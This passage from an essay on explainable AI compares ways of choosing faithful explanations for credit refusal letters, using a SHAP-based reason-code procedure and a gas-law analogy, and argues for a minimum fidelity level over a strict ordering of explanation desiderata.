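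They advise choosing a test by what people will use the explanation for, and reporting the choice with the reasons for it. Those reasons can come from the kind of explanation, the rules that govern it or its purpose. They try this approach on American refusal letters, using a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among the factors with a version of SHAP, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

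The choice of reference is fairly clear in this setting. It should be someone who only just qualifies, because the letter has to explain why this applicant fell short. The procedure allows this, although the Wells Fargo researchers use a much stronger profile in their illustration.

It is harder to decide how to divide joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter listing the top two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the record of her credit use contained a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to look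 for it.

Ranking the factors by what each would change alone can also mislead. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor appears to contribute to the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank the factors. Two lenders could therefore both put fidelity first, choose different reasons for the same refusal, and each have a reasonable argument.

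### A strict order or a minimum

The argument at the start of this section supports a minimum level of fidelity. Neither it nor Dembinsky and colleagues' reason for putting fidelity first justifies a strict order. Faithfulness had the highest average rating in Liao and colleagues' survey, but respondents who wanted only a high minimum, rather than a strict order, might have given the same ratings.

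In the gas example, a strict order favours van der Waals's equation over the ideal gas law even in the 25-litre container, where it changes the answer by 0.4%, and favours any still more accurate equation over van der Waals's. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the ideal gas law in that container but must reject it in the half-litre one. Both choices seem right, and the 1% limit depends on what the engineer is building.

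A minimum also works better when tests disagree. Suppose the bank requires the score to be at least 5 when only the top two facts remain, and no more than 5 when those two are neutralised. Both pairs that include credit history pass, so the bank can choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easier for the applicant to act on. Under a strict order, the winner would depend on which test the bank happened to put first. The bank still has to decide which tests matter for its letters, because debts and income fail both requirements despite their perfect result on the third test.

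People usually object that minimums are arbitrary, and the bank's four explanations showed how much can depend on where they are set. A strict order avoids choosing a number only by making even the smallest difference decisive, which is also a choice, and a stranger one than setting the number at 1%.

Fidelity can still come strictly first if it means only that nothing in the explanation is false. Explanations then either pass or fail, so small differences in fidelity can't decide between them. Many will pass, and we can use the other desiderata to choose among those. But whenever at least one explanation passes, this rule is the same as setting a minimum for fidelity. It also needs a second requirement to exclude an empty sentence, which would pass because it contains nothing false.

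The two rules also differ when every candidate is bad. A strict order still picks one, while a minimum can reject them all. Given Suzuki and Wang's theorem, requiring complete fidelity and limiting length may well rule out every explanation of a large language model. A bank in that position would have to lower the minimum, accept a longer explanation or use a simpler model, and it is better for the bank to find this out than to send the least bad letter.
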